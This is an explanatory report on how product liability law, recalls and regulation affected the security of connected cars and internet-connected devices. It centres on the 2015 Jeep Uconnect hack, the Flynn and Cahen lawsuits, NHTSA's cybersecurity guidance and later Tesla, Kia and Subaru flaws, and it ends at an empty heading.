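# Did product liability improve the security of connected cars and internet-connected devices?

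## How liability is supposed to make products more secure

Product liability is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injury or damage caused by their defective products. Courts worked out much of it in cases about lathes, delivery trucks and exploding soda bottles. Cars, cameras, routers and pacemakers now run on software and connect to other devices. That connection brings a new kind of fault called a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can use. Vulnerabilities have led to lawsuits, recalls, official penalties and new laws for more than a decade. It is less clear whether the products became more secure as a result, and how much of any improvement came from liability.

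The main argument for liability is that companies will spend money on preventing hacks if they must pay for the harm hacks cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists deterring harmful conduct as one of three purposes of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes product liability. The other two are compensating injured people and punishing wrongdoers. Butler (2017), in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, argued that product liability suits insecure devices unusually well, because suing hackers achieves little and the manufacturer can often prevent the harm cheaply.

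### Four kinds of pressure

People use "liability" loosely for almost any legal trouble that follows a hack, so it covers four kinds of pressure that work through different people and at different times.

Private lawsuits come from those who say they suffered a loss: an injured driver, a group of buyers in a class action, or an insurer. An insurer sues through subrogation, the right to recover from the party at fault what it paid its own customer. Only these private suits are product liability in the strict sense, and even they often include other claims, such as breach of warranty.

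A recall is a formal campaign, backed by a safety regulator, to repair or withdraw a defective product. It can happen before anyone is injured and without a jury finding the maker at fault. Manufacturers sometimes prefer a service campaign, which is a voluntary repair offer without the legal duties of a recall, though the software patch may be the same.

Regulators and state attorneys general can also bring cases. Many of these end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated practices, usually for many years. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, describes such actions by the US Federal Trade Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission as sporadic and says they do nothing to compensate the people harmed. Some statutes do not let victims sue at all. The New Republic cites a 2006 Indiana law on data breaches, which the state attorney general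 can enforce but affected customers cannot sue under. An enforcement case may also depend on whether a company described its security truthfully, which it can do even if its product is weak.

Finally, a market-access rule sets requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services* (McFadden, Wood and colleagues, 2019) proposed such rules for consumer devices. Software would have to be updatable, default passwords could not be easy to guess, and makers would have to follow standards for vulnerability disclosure. In practice, that last requirement means having a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published way for researchers to report flaws. The paper proposed holding stricter technical requirements in reserve, because these could raise prices and encourage a black market in non-compliant devices. Unlike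 a lawsuit, a market-access rule applies to every maker in the market at once, before anyone is harmed.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff can sue for negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury that the law recognizes. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

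To win a strict product liability claim, a plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The plaintiff does not have to show that the seller was careless. The outcome depends mostly on what counts as defective. A product can have a manufacturing defect, which is a mistake in making one unit, such as a cracked part; a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan and so present in every unit; or a defect in its warnings. Most security flaws look like design defects, because every copy of the software contains them. Some lawyers would treat certain coding errors as manufacturing defects, for which liability is strictest, but Butler expects courts to analyze most claims about insecure devices as design cases.

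Courts have two main tests for a design defect, and the Supreme Court of California accepted either in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). It held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts answered that seat belts would have made it more dangerous, because an operator sometimes has to get out fast.

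The consumer-expectations test works poorly for security. Butler points out that someone who buys a video recorder probably has no expectations about how its software behaves, and may never notice a hacker using it to attack a website.

The remaining test weighs risks against benefits, and lawyers call it the risk-utility test. *Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts, describes how it works. The plaintiff names a safer design that was practical and technically feasible when the product left the maker. The jury compares the safety gained with the drawbacks of the change, including its cost and any loss of usefulness. If leaving out the safer design made the product "not reasonably safe", the design was defective. A better alternative does not by itself prove a defect, because several designs of the same product can all be reasonably safe. The usual shorthand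 for the test is a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a maker should take a precaution when B < PL. B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a camera ships with the same default password on every unit. Giving each unit its own password would cost little and take nothing away from the camera, and Butler thinks a court would probably call the lack of unique passwords a design defect. The maker could reply that owners can change the password, since New Jersey Courts let a jury weigh whether users could have avoided the danger by taking care. But the jury may also consider whether users knew of the danger, and most camera owners are not thinking about botnets, the networks of hijacked devices that attackers control remotely. A coding error in a protocol that many manufacturers share is a harder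 case, because the maker may have had no practical way of finding it.

Another difficulty is that courts have traditionally judged a product as it was on the day of sale, but researchers may discover a way to attack it years later. According to Butler, more than half of US states recognize a duty to warn after the sale if the risk justifies it. However, an owner who receives a warning may be unable to repair the device.

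### Four obstacles in security cases

These rules can apply to products that contain software. Musser cites suits that courts allowed over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a computer chip. In both cases, a malfunction caused a physical injury without any attacker being involved, which is rare in security claims.

When a researcher shows that a car can be hacked, owners of cars with the same flaw may be unable to sue if nobody has been hurt. US federal courts require a plaintiff to have an actual or imminent injury, a rule known as standing, and the possibility that a criminal may one day use the flaw may not be enough. Owners can argue instead that they paid too much for an insecure car, as Jeep owners did after a 2015 hacking demonstration. A flaw can also cost money without any attack. After researchers found a severe flaw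 in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Yet Musser notes that such costs closely resemble repair costs, which buyers normally bear unless a warranty covers them.

**Purely financial loss.** Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate financial loss that comes without injury or damage to other property. Courts want contracts to settle who bears the loss between a buyer and a seller, and they fear unlimited liability between strangers. Musser (2025) explains in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that software makes this fear worse because every customer has the same code, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, and the losses then spread to people who never dealt with the maker. He draws a comparison with a case in which a tenant sued the electricity company Con Edison after falling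 on the stairs during a blackout. New York's highest court dismissed the suit to limit liability, even though the tenant had been physically injured.

The rule varies from state to state. In a suit over a data breach at the retailer Target, a court reviewed the rule in eleven states and found that in six of them it did not bar the claims at that early stage. Butler argues that many victims of device-based attacks suffer property damage, citing a survey in which more than half of the companies attacked had to replace hardware or software. But the draft legal restatement he relies on defines property damage as damage to tangible property, and replacing software does not obviously qualify, which weakens his argument.

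The person who directly harms the victim is usually a hacker. Courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable for hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter fired, fertilizer that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that a poisoner tampered with. One exception to this reasoning is a 1970 case that Musser discusses, in which a landlord had to pay for an assault on a tenant because he knew of a run of assaults in the building and had stopped employing a doorman. Butler thinks device makers are in a similar position, given how often reports have warned that hackers take over insecure devices. Whether the comparison holds depends on how specific the warning must be. The landlord knew about crimes in his own hallways, while a camera maker may know only that cameras in general get hacked. The comparison becomes much closer once criminals are using a published method against one particular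 model.

**Contract terms.** Software licenses commonly disclaim warranties and limit what customers can recover, and Musser reports that courts routinely enforce these terms even when customers had no chance to negotiate. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $50 camera, and Musser expects that victims of identity theft would almost never sue if they could not join a class action. A contract term that bars class actions can therefore end a small claim without anyone deciding whether the product was defective.

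A plaintiff who avoids one obstacle tends to meet another. A company that a botnet knocks offline never agreed to the camera maker's license, but its loss is mostly financial and a criminal caused it. The camera's owner has a contract with someone but often has no loss. The strongest security claim would come from someone who suffered physical injury or property damage in an attack that the maker had specific reason to expect.

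### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to illustrate how liability affects a manufacturer. A company is about to sell one million devices with a known vulnerability. A fix would cost $5 a unit, or $5 million in total, and would prevent $20 million of expected harm.

| Share of the harm the maker expects to pay | Expected bill without the fix | Cost of the fix | Cheaper choice for the maker |
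|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20 million | $5 million | Make the fix |
| 10% | $2 million | $5 million | Leave the flaw |
| None | $0 | $5 million | Leave the flaw |

In every row, the fix costs $5 million (B) and prevents $20 million in expected harm (PL), so it is worth making, and the design without it is defective under the Hand formula. Only the amount the maker expects to pay changes from row to row. The maker saves money by making the fix only if it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm, so a higher chance of losing in court doesn't change what it builds if its expected share stays below that.

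The obstacles can easily reduce the share of the harm that the maker pays for to 10%. Suppose $12 million of the harm is purely financial and the economic loss rule excludes it. If the victims who suffered a quarter of the remaining $8 million in harm sue and win, the maker pays $2 million. Legal fees and bad publicity strengthen the incentive to fix the devices, and a company may face both even when it wins. Under a market-access rule, the maker cannot sell the devices without the fix. If they earn a profit of $30 each, the maker weighs a $5 million fix against $30 million in profit, and its expected liability hardly matters.

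In principle, customer demand could get the flaw fixed without the courts. The flaw causes $20 of expected harm per device, so an owner who knew about that harm and bore it would pay $5 more to avoid it. McFadden and colleagues give two reasons why this does not happen. First, buyers cannot easily tell a secure device from an insecure one, so if a maker spends the $5, its device costs more than a rival's but looks no more secure. They cite a 2015 analysis of ten common types of device, which found serious vulnerabilities in 70% that shoppers could not have learned about from the box. Second, part of the harm falls on strangers, such as the owner of a website attacked by hijacked cameras. A security label would help with the first problem but do little for the second, because buyers would still have little reason to pay to protect others.

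### How to judge whether liability worked

The first thing to establish in each case is what the manufacturer changed. It may have patched the flaw, redesigned the next model, set up a way to deliver updates, or only paid money and published a policy. A manufacturer can pay a large settlement without changing the product.

The next step is to compare the date of the change with the dates of the lawsuit, recall, order or new rule. A lawsuit filed after a recall did not cause the recall, but the threat of a lawsuit may have, because a company may repair a product early if its lawyers expect a suit. Internal documents would show whether this happened, but outsiders seldom see them.

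It helps to compare a sued manufacturer with rivals that were not sued. If the rivals made the same change in the same year, a common cause such as publicity, cheaper technology or a coming regulation becomes more likely. The comparison is imperfect because rivals may hear about the lawsuit and act to avoid being sued themselves, a known problem in research on deterrence in other industries.

The last step is a reduction in harm, such as thefts, infected devices and injuries. Even a good patch may not reduce harm much if half the owners never install it or attackers move on to another model. Counts of harm are therefore better evidence than counts of patches, but for many devices nobody has collected them.

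## The 2015 Jeep hack: a quick recall and a lawsuit that failed

On July 21, 2015, the magazine *Wired* described how two security researchers had taken remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while one of its journalists was driving it. Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles two days later, but it had known about the flaw for 18 months and had already started to fix it in new cars. Owners sued the company and its supplier soon after the recall. They lost for good in 2022, without any court deciding whether the cars were defective.

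### How the hack worked

The researchers were Charlie Miller, who worked at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive. They got in through Uconnect, a dashboard system from the supplier Harman that handles phone calls, navigation and entertainment. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, explained the mistake in a chronology for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The Uconnect radio had an open communications port that should have been closed, and it accepted commands without checking who sent them. The radio's firewall let outside devices connect by default.

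The cars had a built-in cellular connection, so an attacker could reach the open port from far away. From the radio, the researchers could get to the network linking the car's control units. *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, which reproduces NHTSA's closing summary of the case, lists the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition among the systems they could affect.

This was hard because the researchers first had to work out how the individual control units worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler stated that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, a long time to write the code and physical access to a vehicle. The physical access was presumably for preparation, since the demonstration itself was remote.

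### From the first warning to the recall

Fiat Chrysler learned of the open port in January 2014 from a penetration test, an authorized attack to find weaknesses. According to FCA US, the supplier began work on improvements immediately. From July 2014, new 2015 models left the factory with the port closed and a stricter firewall, and further improvements followed in January and July 2015. But owners of 2013 and 2014 models, whose cars had the same flaw, got no update until July 2015, a year after the repair went into production. The company's chronology gives no reason for the delay.

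Miller and Valasek also shared their findings with the company before publishing them, and eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* credits this with making the patch possible. *Wired* reported that they had been in contact with the company for nearly nine months, so the contact began in the fall of 2014, when the company was already closing the port in new cars.

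The researchers were due to present the full details on August 5, 2015, at Black Hat, a security conference. On July 14 a Fiat Chrysler committee approved a free software update, with emails and letters to tell owners about it. The company told NHTSA of the plan the next day and released the update on July 16. This was a service campaign, and the company had no legal duty to report how many owners took part.

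NHTSA received the researchers' report on July 20. The next day, *Wired* published its article and NHTSA asked Fiat Chrysler to turn the campaign into a safety recall. The company agreed on July 23, though it maintained that the vulnerability was not a "defect" under federal safety law. By then the cellular carrier, Sprint, had blocked access to the port across its network, which ended the known risk of a long-range attack without any action by owners.

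The recall used software that Fiat Chrysler had released a week earlier, so NHTSA's request did not produce the patch, but it changed how owners received it. The company mailed every owner a USB drive with the update, which they could install themselves or take to a dealer. It also had to report its progress to NHTSA each quarter.

NHTSA's *Investigation* (2015), opened on July 24, examined whether the remedy worked, whether the cars had other vulnerabilities and whether the company had counted all the affected models. On August 11 Fiat Chrysler recalled another 7,810 vehicles, all Jeep Renegades. Outside testing found further vulnerabilities, which Sprint or later software updates closed. A company might have done all this in a voluntary campaign, but nobody would have been checking its work.

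Sprint's block took two days, and the patch took two years to reach nearly every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the company's own counts:

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

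These figures slightly overstate how many cars received the software, because "remedied" also covers vehicles that a dealer inspected and found did not need repair, and vehicles that went back into inventory. Even so, very few cars stayed unpatched, which is unusual for a repair that requires the owner to act.

The recall had no known harm to reduce. NHTSA reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the *Wired* article. Most reports involved the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration, but the agency confirmed no hacks. No criminal is known to have exploited the flaw that the recall fixed, which made the owners' lawsuit difficult.

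### Two lawsuits without a victim

The first car-hacking suit, *Cahen v. Toyota*, was already under way when the Jeep story broke. After Senator Ed Markey published a report in early 2015 on weak security across the car industry, a group of owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors. They argued that hacking was bound to happen and that their cars were worth less than they had paid, but they did not claim to know of any car, including their own, that had been hacked. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2015 for lack of standing. The court found the danger too speculative because it depended on a skilled criminal choosing to attack one of these cars. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 2017.

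The Jeep owners had a better starting point because they could cite a particular flaw, a successful attack on a real car and a recall. In *Flynn v. FCA US*, filed in Illinois in August 2015, they sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman for breach of warranty and consumer fraud. They argued mainly that they had overpaid. By their reasoning, a buyer who paid $30,000 for a car that would have sold for $28,000 had its security flaw been known would have lost $2,000 on the day of the sale, even if no hacker ever attacked.

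In September 2016 Judge Michael Reagan dismissed the claims based on a fear of injury or death but let the overpayment claims continue. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), which sided with business, called the decision surprising because most observers had expected him to follow the California court. The economic loss rule barred some of the common-law fraud claims.

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Fiat Chrysler and Harman asked Reagan to reconsider. He refused, but he acknowledged that the allegations in *Cahen* were nearly identical and let the companies ask the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court above him, to settle the question. That court declined in May 2018 without explanation.

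Two months later, Reagan (2018) certified three classes in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al*, which allowed four named plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased one of the recalled cars in Illinois, Michigan or Missouri. He refused to certify a nationwide class because warranty law varies too much between states. When FCA US and Harman asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, they said in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2018) that the three classes had more than 220,000 members and claimed $440 million, or about $2,000 per member.

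On January 7, 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' case, *FCA U.S. LLC v. Flynn*. This allowed *Flynn* to continue but did not decide who was right. Some people in the industry read more into it. SC Media quoted the marketing chief of Argus Cyber Security, which sells car security, who saw the refusal as a very clear statement that carmakers should not sell connected cars without proper protection.

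Reagan retired, and Judge Staci Yandle took over in April 2019. On March 27, 2020, she dismissed the case for lack of standing. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on July 14, 2022.

### What evidence was missing

The owners could get past the early stages because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a new case normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. After discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions, the defendants may dispute those claims. The plaintiffs must then prove standing with evidence showing that the injury is more likely than not.

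The owners had some evidence that they had overpaid. For class certification, Reagan had accepted a method that estimates how much people value security from their choices between cars with different features and prices. He had rejected one based on repair costs because the owners had not explained how it fitted a claim about overpaying. Midpage (2022) reports that a survey expert and an economist later estimated the overpayment at between $5,478 and $8,701 per vehicle, far more than the $2,000 or so implied by the companies' earlier figures.

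When Fiat Chrysler and Harman disputed standing, however, the owners did not cite these estimates to show that they had overpaid. They kept relying on allegations and legal arguments when they needed evidence, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). They cited the expert reports only on appeal, which the Seventh Circuit considered "far too late", according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022).

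Yandle had gone further in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al*. She discussed the survey and still found no real loss, because nothing showed that the market for these cars had changed. The owners had no evidence that resale values had fallen in Kelley Blue Book, a standard price guide. None of them claimed to have sold a car at a loss, stopped driving one or had any trouble with Uconnect. Data showing that used Jeep prices fell relative to those of similar cars after July 2015 would have been much stronger evidence than a survey.

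If Yandle was right, a survey of what buyers say they would pay will not be enough in future cases, however well the lawyers use it. The Seventh Circuit did not decide that point, because the owners had failed to use their evidence in time. It also corrected her order to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction, meaning the courts had no power to decide the rest of the case.

Yandle also explained why buyers can sometimes sue over a product that has not yet failed them. Parents once had standing to seek refunds for toy beads that could poison children, although their own children were unharmed. Car owners had standing to sue over airbags that could go off without a crash, although theirs had not. In both cases the product had already failed for other people, whereas the only Jeep known to have been hacked was the one in the researchers' experiment.

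Yandle doubted that Uconnect was defective. The owners' expert wanted secure gateways between parts of the car's network, a system to detect intruders, and six separate network segments instead of two. Yandle answered that any product could be made safer. That does not decide whether a product is defective under the risk-utility test, but because the case ended on standing, nobody had to compare the cost of a gateway with the risk it would have removed.

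### How rare such rulings are

In *Will Products Liability Litigation Help Protect IoT Users from Cyber-Physical Attacks?*, Fichtner and Strader (2022) asked whether any US court had held a manufacturer liable because a hacker could take physical control of a connected device. They searched a large legal database, now called Nexis Uni, for federal decisions, state appeal decisions and law review articles, combining "products liability" with "internet", "security" or "Internet of Things" and trying many variations. They found only two cases that raised this question, *Cahen* and *Flynn*, and both had ended before trial.

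Their search would miss private settlements, many rulings by state trial courts and cases in which nobody used the phrase "products liability". It also covered only hacked devices, so it would not count suits over the Hyundai and Kia thefts, which did not require an internet connection. The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Flynn* came after their search but does not change the result, because it upheld a dismissal they had already counted.

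Fichtner and Strader note that some lawyers had expected a wave of lawsuits around 2015. The precedent was the suits of the late 1960s and 1970s, which helped push carmakers toward safer designs and led to new safety rules. Those suits, however, followed crashes that had injured people.

They also identify a defense that could weaken future claims. If a manufacturer warns owners about a flaw and offers a patch, an owner who keeps using the product without installing it may have accepted the risk, and the manufacturer might owe nothing. Mailing a USB drive therefore protects the company as well as the driver, which gives manufacturers a reason to send patches promptly but less reason to design products that update themselves.

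### Whether the lawsuit had an effect anyway

A lawsuit can be expensive for a company even if it eventually wins. *Flynn* lasted almost seven years, including the appeal. Fiat Chrysler and Harman filed seven motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide claims without a trial, and both sides hired experts. If the companies had put their chance of losing at only 10%, the $440 million claim would have meant an expected loss of $44 million before legal fees.

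The companies told the Supreme Court that class actions often settle once a judge certifies the class, when the pressure on a defendant is greatest. They also quoted one of the owners' lawyers, who had predicted a "tidal wave" of similar cases. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, but other companies took an interest. The law firm Wiley Rein (2018) filed a brief supporting Fiat Chrysler on behalf of the wireless industry's trade association, a drone and robotics association and a legal advocacy group.

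Discovery can also force a company to reveal what it knew. Fichtner and Strader describe a child who was severely burned when a "tip-proof" vaporizer tipped over. Her lawsuit revealed that the manufacturer already knew of other children with the same injury. In *Flynn*, Reagan found evidence suggesting that Fiat Chrysler knew of the alleged defects when it sold the cars, and press coverage repeated the owners' claim that the company had known since 2011. But the public did not see all of the evidence. The Supreme Court let the owners file their response to the companies' petition under seal, and the public got only a redacted copy.

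The lawsuit clearly put pressure on Fiat Chrysler. Whether that pressure changed any cars is harder to establish, and the dates help:

| Step by Fiat Chrysler or its carrier | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the port in new 2015 models | July 2014 | A penetration test had found the flaw |
| Releasing a patch for cars on the road | July 16, 2015 | The researchers had shared their work and were about to publish |
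| Blocking the port on Sprint's network | July 22–23, 2015 | *Wired* had published its article |
| Recalling the cars | July 23, 2015 | *Wired* had published, and NHTSA had asked for a recall |
| Paying outside researchers for reports of flaws | July 2016 | *Flynn* was under way |
| Fitting secure gateways to many new models | From the 2018 model year | *Flynn* was still under way |

The first four steps came before *Flynn*, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the fix or the recall. When Fiat Chrysler closed the port in new cars, no owner had yet sued any carmaker over hacking.

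Fear of a much worse lawsuit might have pushed the company to fix the flaw. If a hacker had caused a fatal crash through a port that the company had known about since January 2014, the victims would have had a physical injury and proof that the company knew of the danger. That threat existed for 18 months, yet owners of older cars got their patch only when publication was close. The company may have worried about a fatal crash, but it was the researchers' deadline that made it hurry.

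The lawsuit is more likely to have influenced the last two steps in the table, but rivals were taking similar steps. Tesla, which was not a defendant in *Cahen*, began paying the public for reports of security flaws in June 2015, before the Jeep article. General Motors was a defendant, but it introduced its vulnerability disclosure policy in January 2016, after the trial court had dismissed the case. In August 2015, carmakers set up Auto-ISAC, a center for sharing information about security threats, which they had been planning since 2014. Harman was a defendant in *Flynn* when it bought TowerSec, a car security company, in early 2016, but its product had also just been at the center of a recall.

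The secure gateways block unauthorized commands from reaching the car's control units, and the owners' expert had listed them among the protections the Jeeps lacked. Fiat Chrysler may have added them partly to help defend against future claims. But Miller and Valasek had exposed the same weakness when they got from the radio to the brakes, so the company's engineers would have had good reason to add gateways even if nobody had sued.

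## Car security flaws since 2015 and how few led to recalls

Recalls over hacking stayed very rare after the Jeep recall. A search finds only two from 2015 to 2025, both by Fiat Chrysler in the summer of 2015, out of nearly 10,000 vehicle recalls of all kinds. Researchers kept finding serious flaws, and carmakers fixed several of them without a recall.

### When a vulnerability is a safety defect

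Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In April 2016, NHTSA (2016) proposed guidance on applying this rule to new technology, which treats software as motor vehicle equipment, so faulty code can require a recall just as a faulty carburetor can.

NHTSA often establishes a defect in a mechanical part by counting failures on the road, but a vulnerability may have caused none because nobody has attacked yet. NHTSA's position was that a defect exists even without failures if engineers know the cause of the problem. It also relied on a 1977 ruling about carburetors that could start engine fires, which found that even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries could be an unreasonable risk when the danger was that serious. NHTSA therefore has a much easier task than the owners in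 *Flynn*, who had to prove an injury.

The proposal listed five factors for judging a vulnerability: how long ago it was discovered, how much expertise an attack takes, how much outsiders know about the system, how much time an attacker has, and how specialized the attacker's equipment must be. The Jeep flaw was a mixed case by these factors because it was old but hard to exploit. The proposal also said that NHTSA may require a recall if a vulnerability gives remote access to the brakes, steering or acceleration, as the Jeep flaw did.

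NHTSA left this test out of its final bulletin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that NHTSA expected to issue its guidance on vulnerabilities by the end of March 2016. After some commenters asked for more review of the cybersecurity parts, NHTSA (2016) published a final bulletin in September that covered only automated driving and similar safety technology. The agency left cybersecurity to later guidance but said it still had authority over it.

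That authority covers safety, which is narrower than security. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning issued with NHTSA, noted that not every hack puts people at risk of physical harm. Someone who tracks a car or unlocks it to steal a laptop harms the owner without making a crash more likely. NHTSA did not order a recall even over the wave of Hyundai and Kia thefts.

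### What NHTSA recommends but does not require

NHTSA also publishes advice on building secure cars. The current edition, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), updates the first, from 2016, and contains 45 general and 25 technical recommendations. It recommends that manufacturers put a senior executive in charge of product security, have people outside the development team test for weaknesses, and give researchers a confidential way to report flaws. It also recommends that they keep a list of the software in each control unit, so that they can quickly work out which cars a new vulnerability affects, and that they consider a yearly security audit.

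Some of the advice to carmakers reads like a response to the Jeep case. They should limit connections between wireless units and the systems that control braking and steering. When they discover a flaw, they should have a plan for cars already on the road as well as for future models. Fiat Chrysler had fixed the Jeep flaw in new cars a year before it fixed older ones.

All of this guidance is voluntary, whereas in markets that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs an approved security process before it can sell cars. Several commenters wanted more precise wording, but NHTSA declined to define terms such as "end-of-life", partly because a definition might seem to limit a manufacturer's existing duties. As a result, the guidance does not specify how many years a carmaker should keep fixing its software.

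The recommendations could still matter in a product liability case, where an injured driver's lawyer could cite the advice on separating networks as evidence that a safer design was practical. The maker could answer that the agency called the advice optional. Neither argument was tested in *Cahen* or *Flynn*.

### Counting the security recalls

The count of two recalls comes from one general web search for recalls whose stated defect was unauthorized access or a cybersecurity weakness. The first is the main Jeep recall, which TruckCodex's *Recall 15V461000* lists at 1,416,903 vehicles. The second is the small Jeep Renegade recall of August 2015, whose notice PlainRecalls reposted. Both notices describe radio software that could give outsiders access to the car's control systems.

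The count of two recalls is a minimum, because the search did not cover NHTSA's database and would miss any notice that described a security problem in other words, such as a "software error" in a door lock. A full count would require reading thousands of defect descriptions.

The yearly figures in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) add up to 9,821 vehicle recalls from 2015 to 2025. The two security recalls found in the search are about one in 5,000 of these. Even if the search missed another 48, security would account for only about one recall in 200.

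Carmakers recall cars over software more often than they used to. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026), from a site that tracks these recalls, counted 110 software recalls in 2021, 186 in 2024 and 202 in 2025. Other counts for 2025 differ widely. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* gave 232, while Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) cites 119 from the company Recall Masters. The definitions probably differ, for instance on whether to include mechanical faults that new software can correct. These recalls mostly concern software that fails without being attacked. AutoSoftToday (2025) found that backup cameras were the most common problem, followed by faults such as dashboard malfunctions and loss of power.

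### Three flaws fixed without a recall

In September 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, showed that they could apply the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from 12 miles away. Tesla sent its cars a software update within ten days of receiving their report and said the risk to customers had been very low. Five months earlier, NHTSA had named remote access to the brakes as possible grounds for a recall, but no recall followed. In the same week as the demonstration, the agency published the final bulletin that put off the subject of cybersecurity.

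The next two flaws were in company websites. On June 11, 2024, Sam Curry and three other researchers told Kia about a weakness that would have let a hacker locate, unlock or start millions of its cars. Kia replied on August 14 that it had fixed the problem, and the researchers published their findings in late September. In November 2024, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, found a similar weakness in an internal Subaru site for Starlink, the company's connected-car service. It exposed cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and a year of their location history. Subaru fixed the weakness within a day of their report.

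| Flaw | Cars exposed | Most serious access | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep and other Fiat Chrysler models, 2015 | 1.4 million | Brakes and steering | 18 months from discovery to a patch for older cars |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Model S cars with the affected software | Brakes | Within 10 days of the report |
| Kia website, 2024 | Millions | Location, locks and engine start | 64 days from the report |
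| Subaru Starlink, 2024 | Millions | Location history, locks and engine start | Within 1 day of the report |

The researchers reported no criminal use of the Kia or Subaru flaw, so an owner who sued over either would probably have lacked standing, as in *Flynn*. Kia's lawyers may have considered the threat of a lawsuit, but the more immediate pressure came from researchers who were asking for updates and intended to publish.

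### Why a fix on a server reaches every car

Kia and Subaru had an advantage over Fiat Chrysler because the flaws were on their own computers. Fixing a company's website protects every car that depends on it, including cars whose owners would miss a recall letter because they have moved or don't open their mail. Sprint's network block likewise protected the Jeeps without their owners having to do anything.

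GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) explains that the manufacturer notifies the owner of a recall by letter and the owner usually has to take the car to a dealer, but federal law does not require individual owners to get the repair. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), manufacturers repaired on average 65.8% of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The Jeep recall reached 98% in 18 months, far above that average.

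Age makes the biggest difference. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) measured the share of cars repaired by the fifth quarterly report, for recalls from 2018 to 2022:

| Age of the oldest car in the recall | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 84% |
| 4 to 9 years | 63% |
| 10 years or more | 34% |

If a recall covered one million cars and only 34% had been repaired more than a year later, 660,000 would still have the flaw, leaving many targets for an attacker who knew about it. Delay makes this worse. About 67% of recalled cars were repaired when a repair was available within 60 days, compared with about 45% when owners had to wait more than a year.

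Manufacturers often cannot find the owners of older cars. According to NHTSA, one manufacturer concluded from its certified-mail records that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be getting its notices. Cars change hands, and the registration records that manufacturers buy may contain an old address. Newer cars go back to the dealer for routine service, where a mechanic can also install an update.

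An over-the-air update, which the car downloads through its own connection, avoids the trip to the dealer. According to NHTSA, manufacturers used such updates for at least part of the remedy in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles from 2021 to 2025, or 14% of all those recalled. The agency's published averages combine these cars with cars that dealers repaired, so they don't show how much better the updates do. Software recalls as a whole don't guarantee a quick repair. In 2025, AutoSoftToday put the completion rate for the previous year's software recalls at 59.8%. Many software recalls still require a dealer, including all three that AutoSoftToday's *Weekly Recalls* (2025) listed for the first days of September 2025.

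A server fix has no completion rate like a recall's, because individual cars need no repair. It also leaves almost no public record, whereas the Jeep recall came with quarterly reports and an investigation. The public learned of the Kia and Subaru flaws from the people who found them, and a company that finds and fixes a similar flaw itself may never disclose it. A server fix also cannot remove a weakness in the car's own computers, although it may block one route to it.

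### Early fixes or an inactive regulator?

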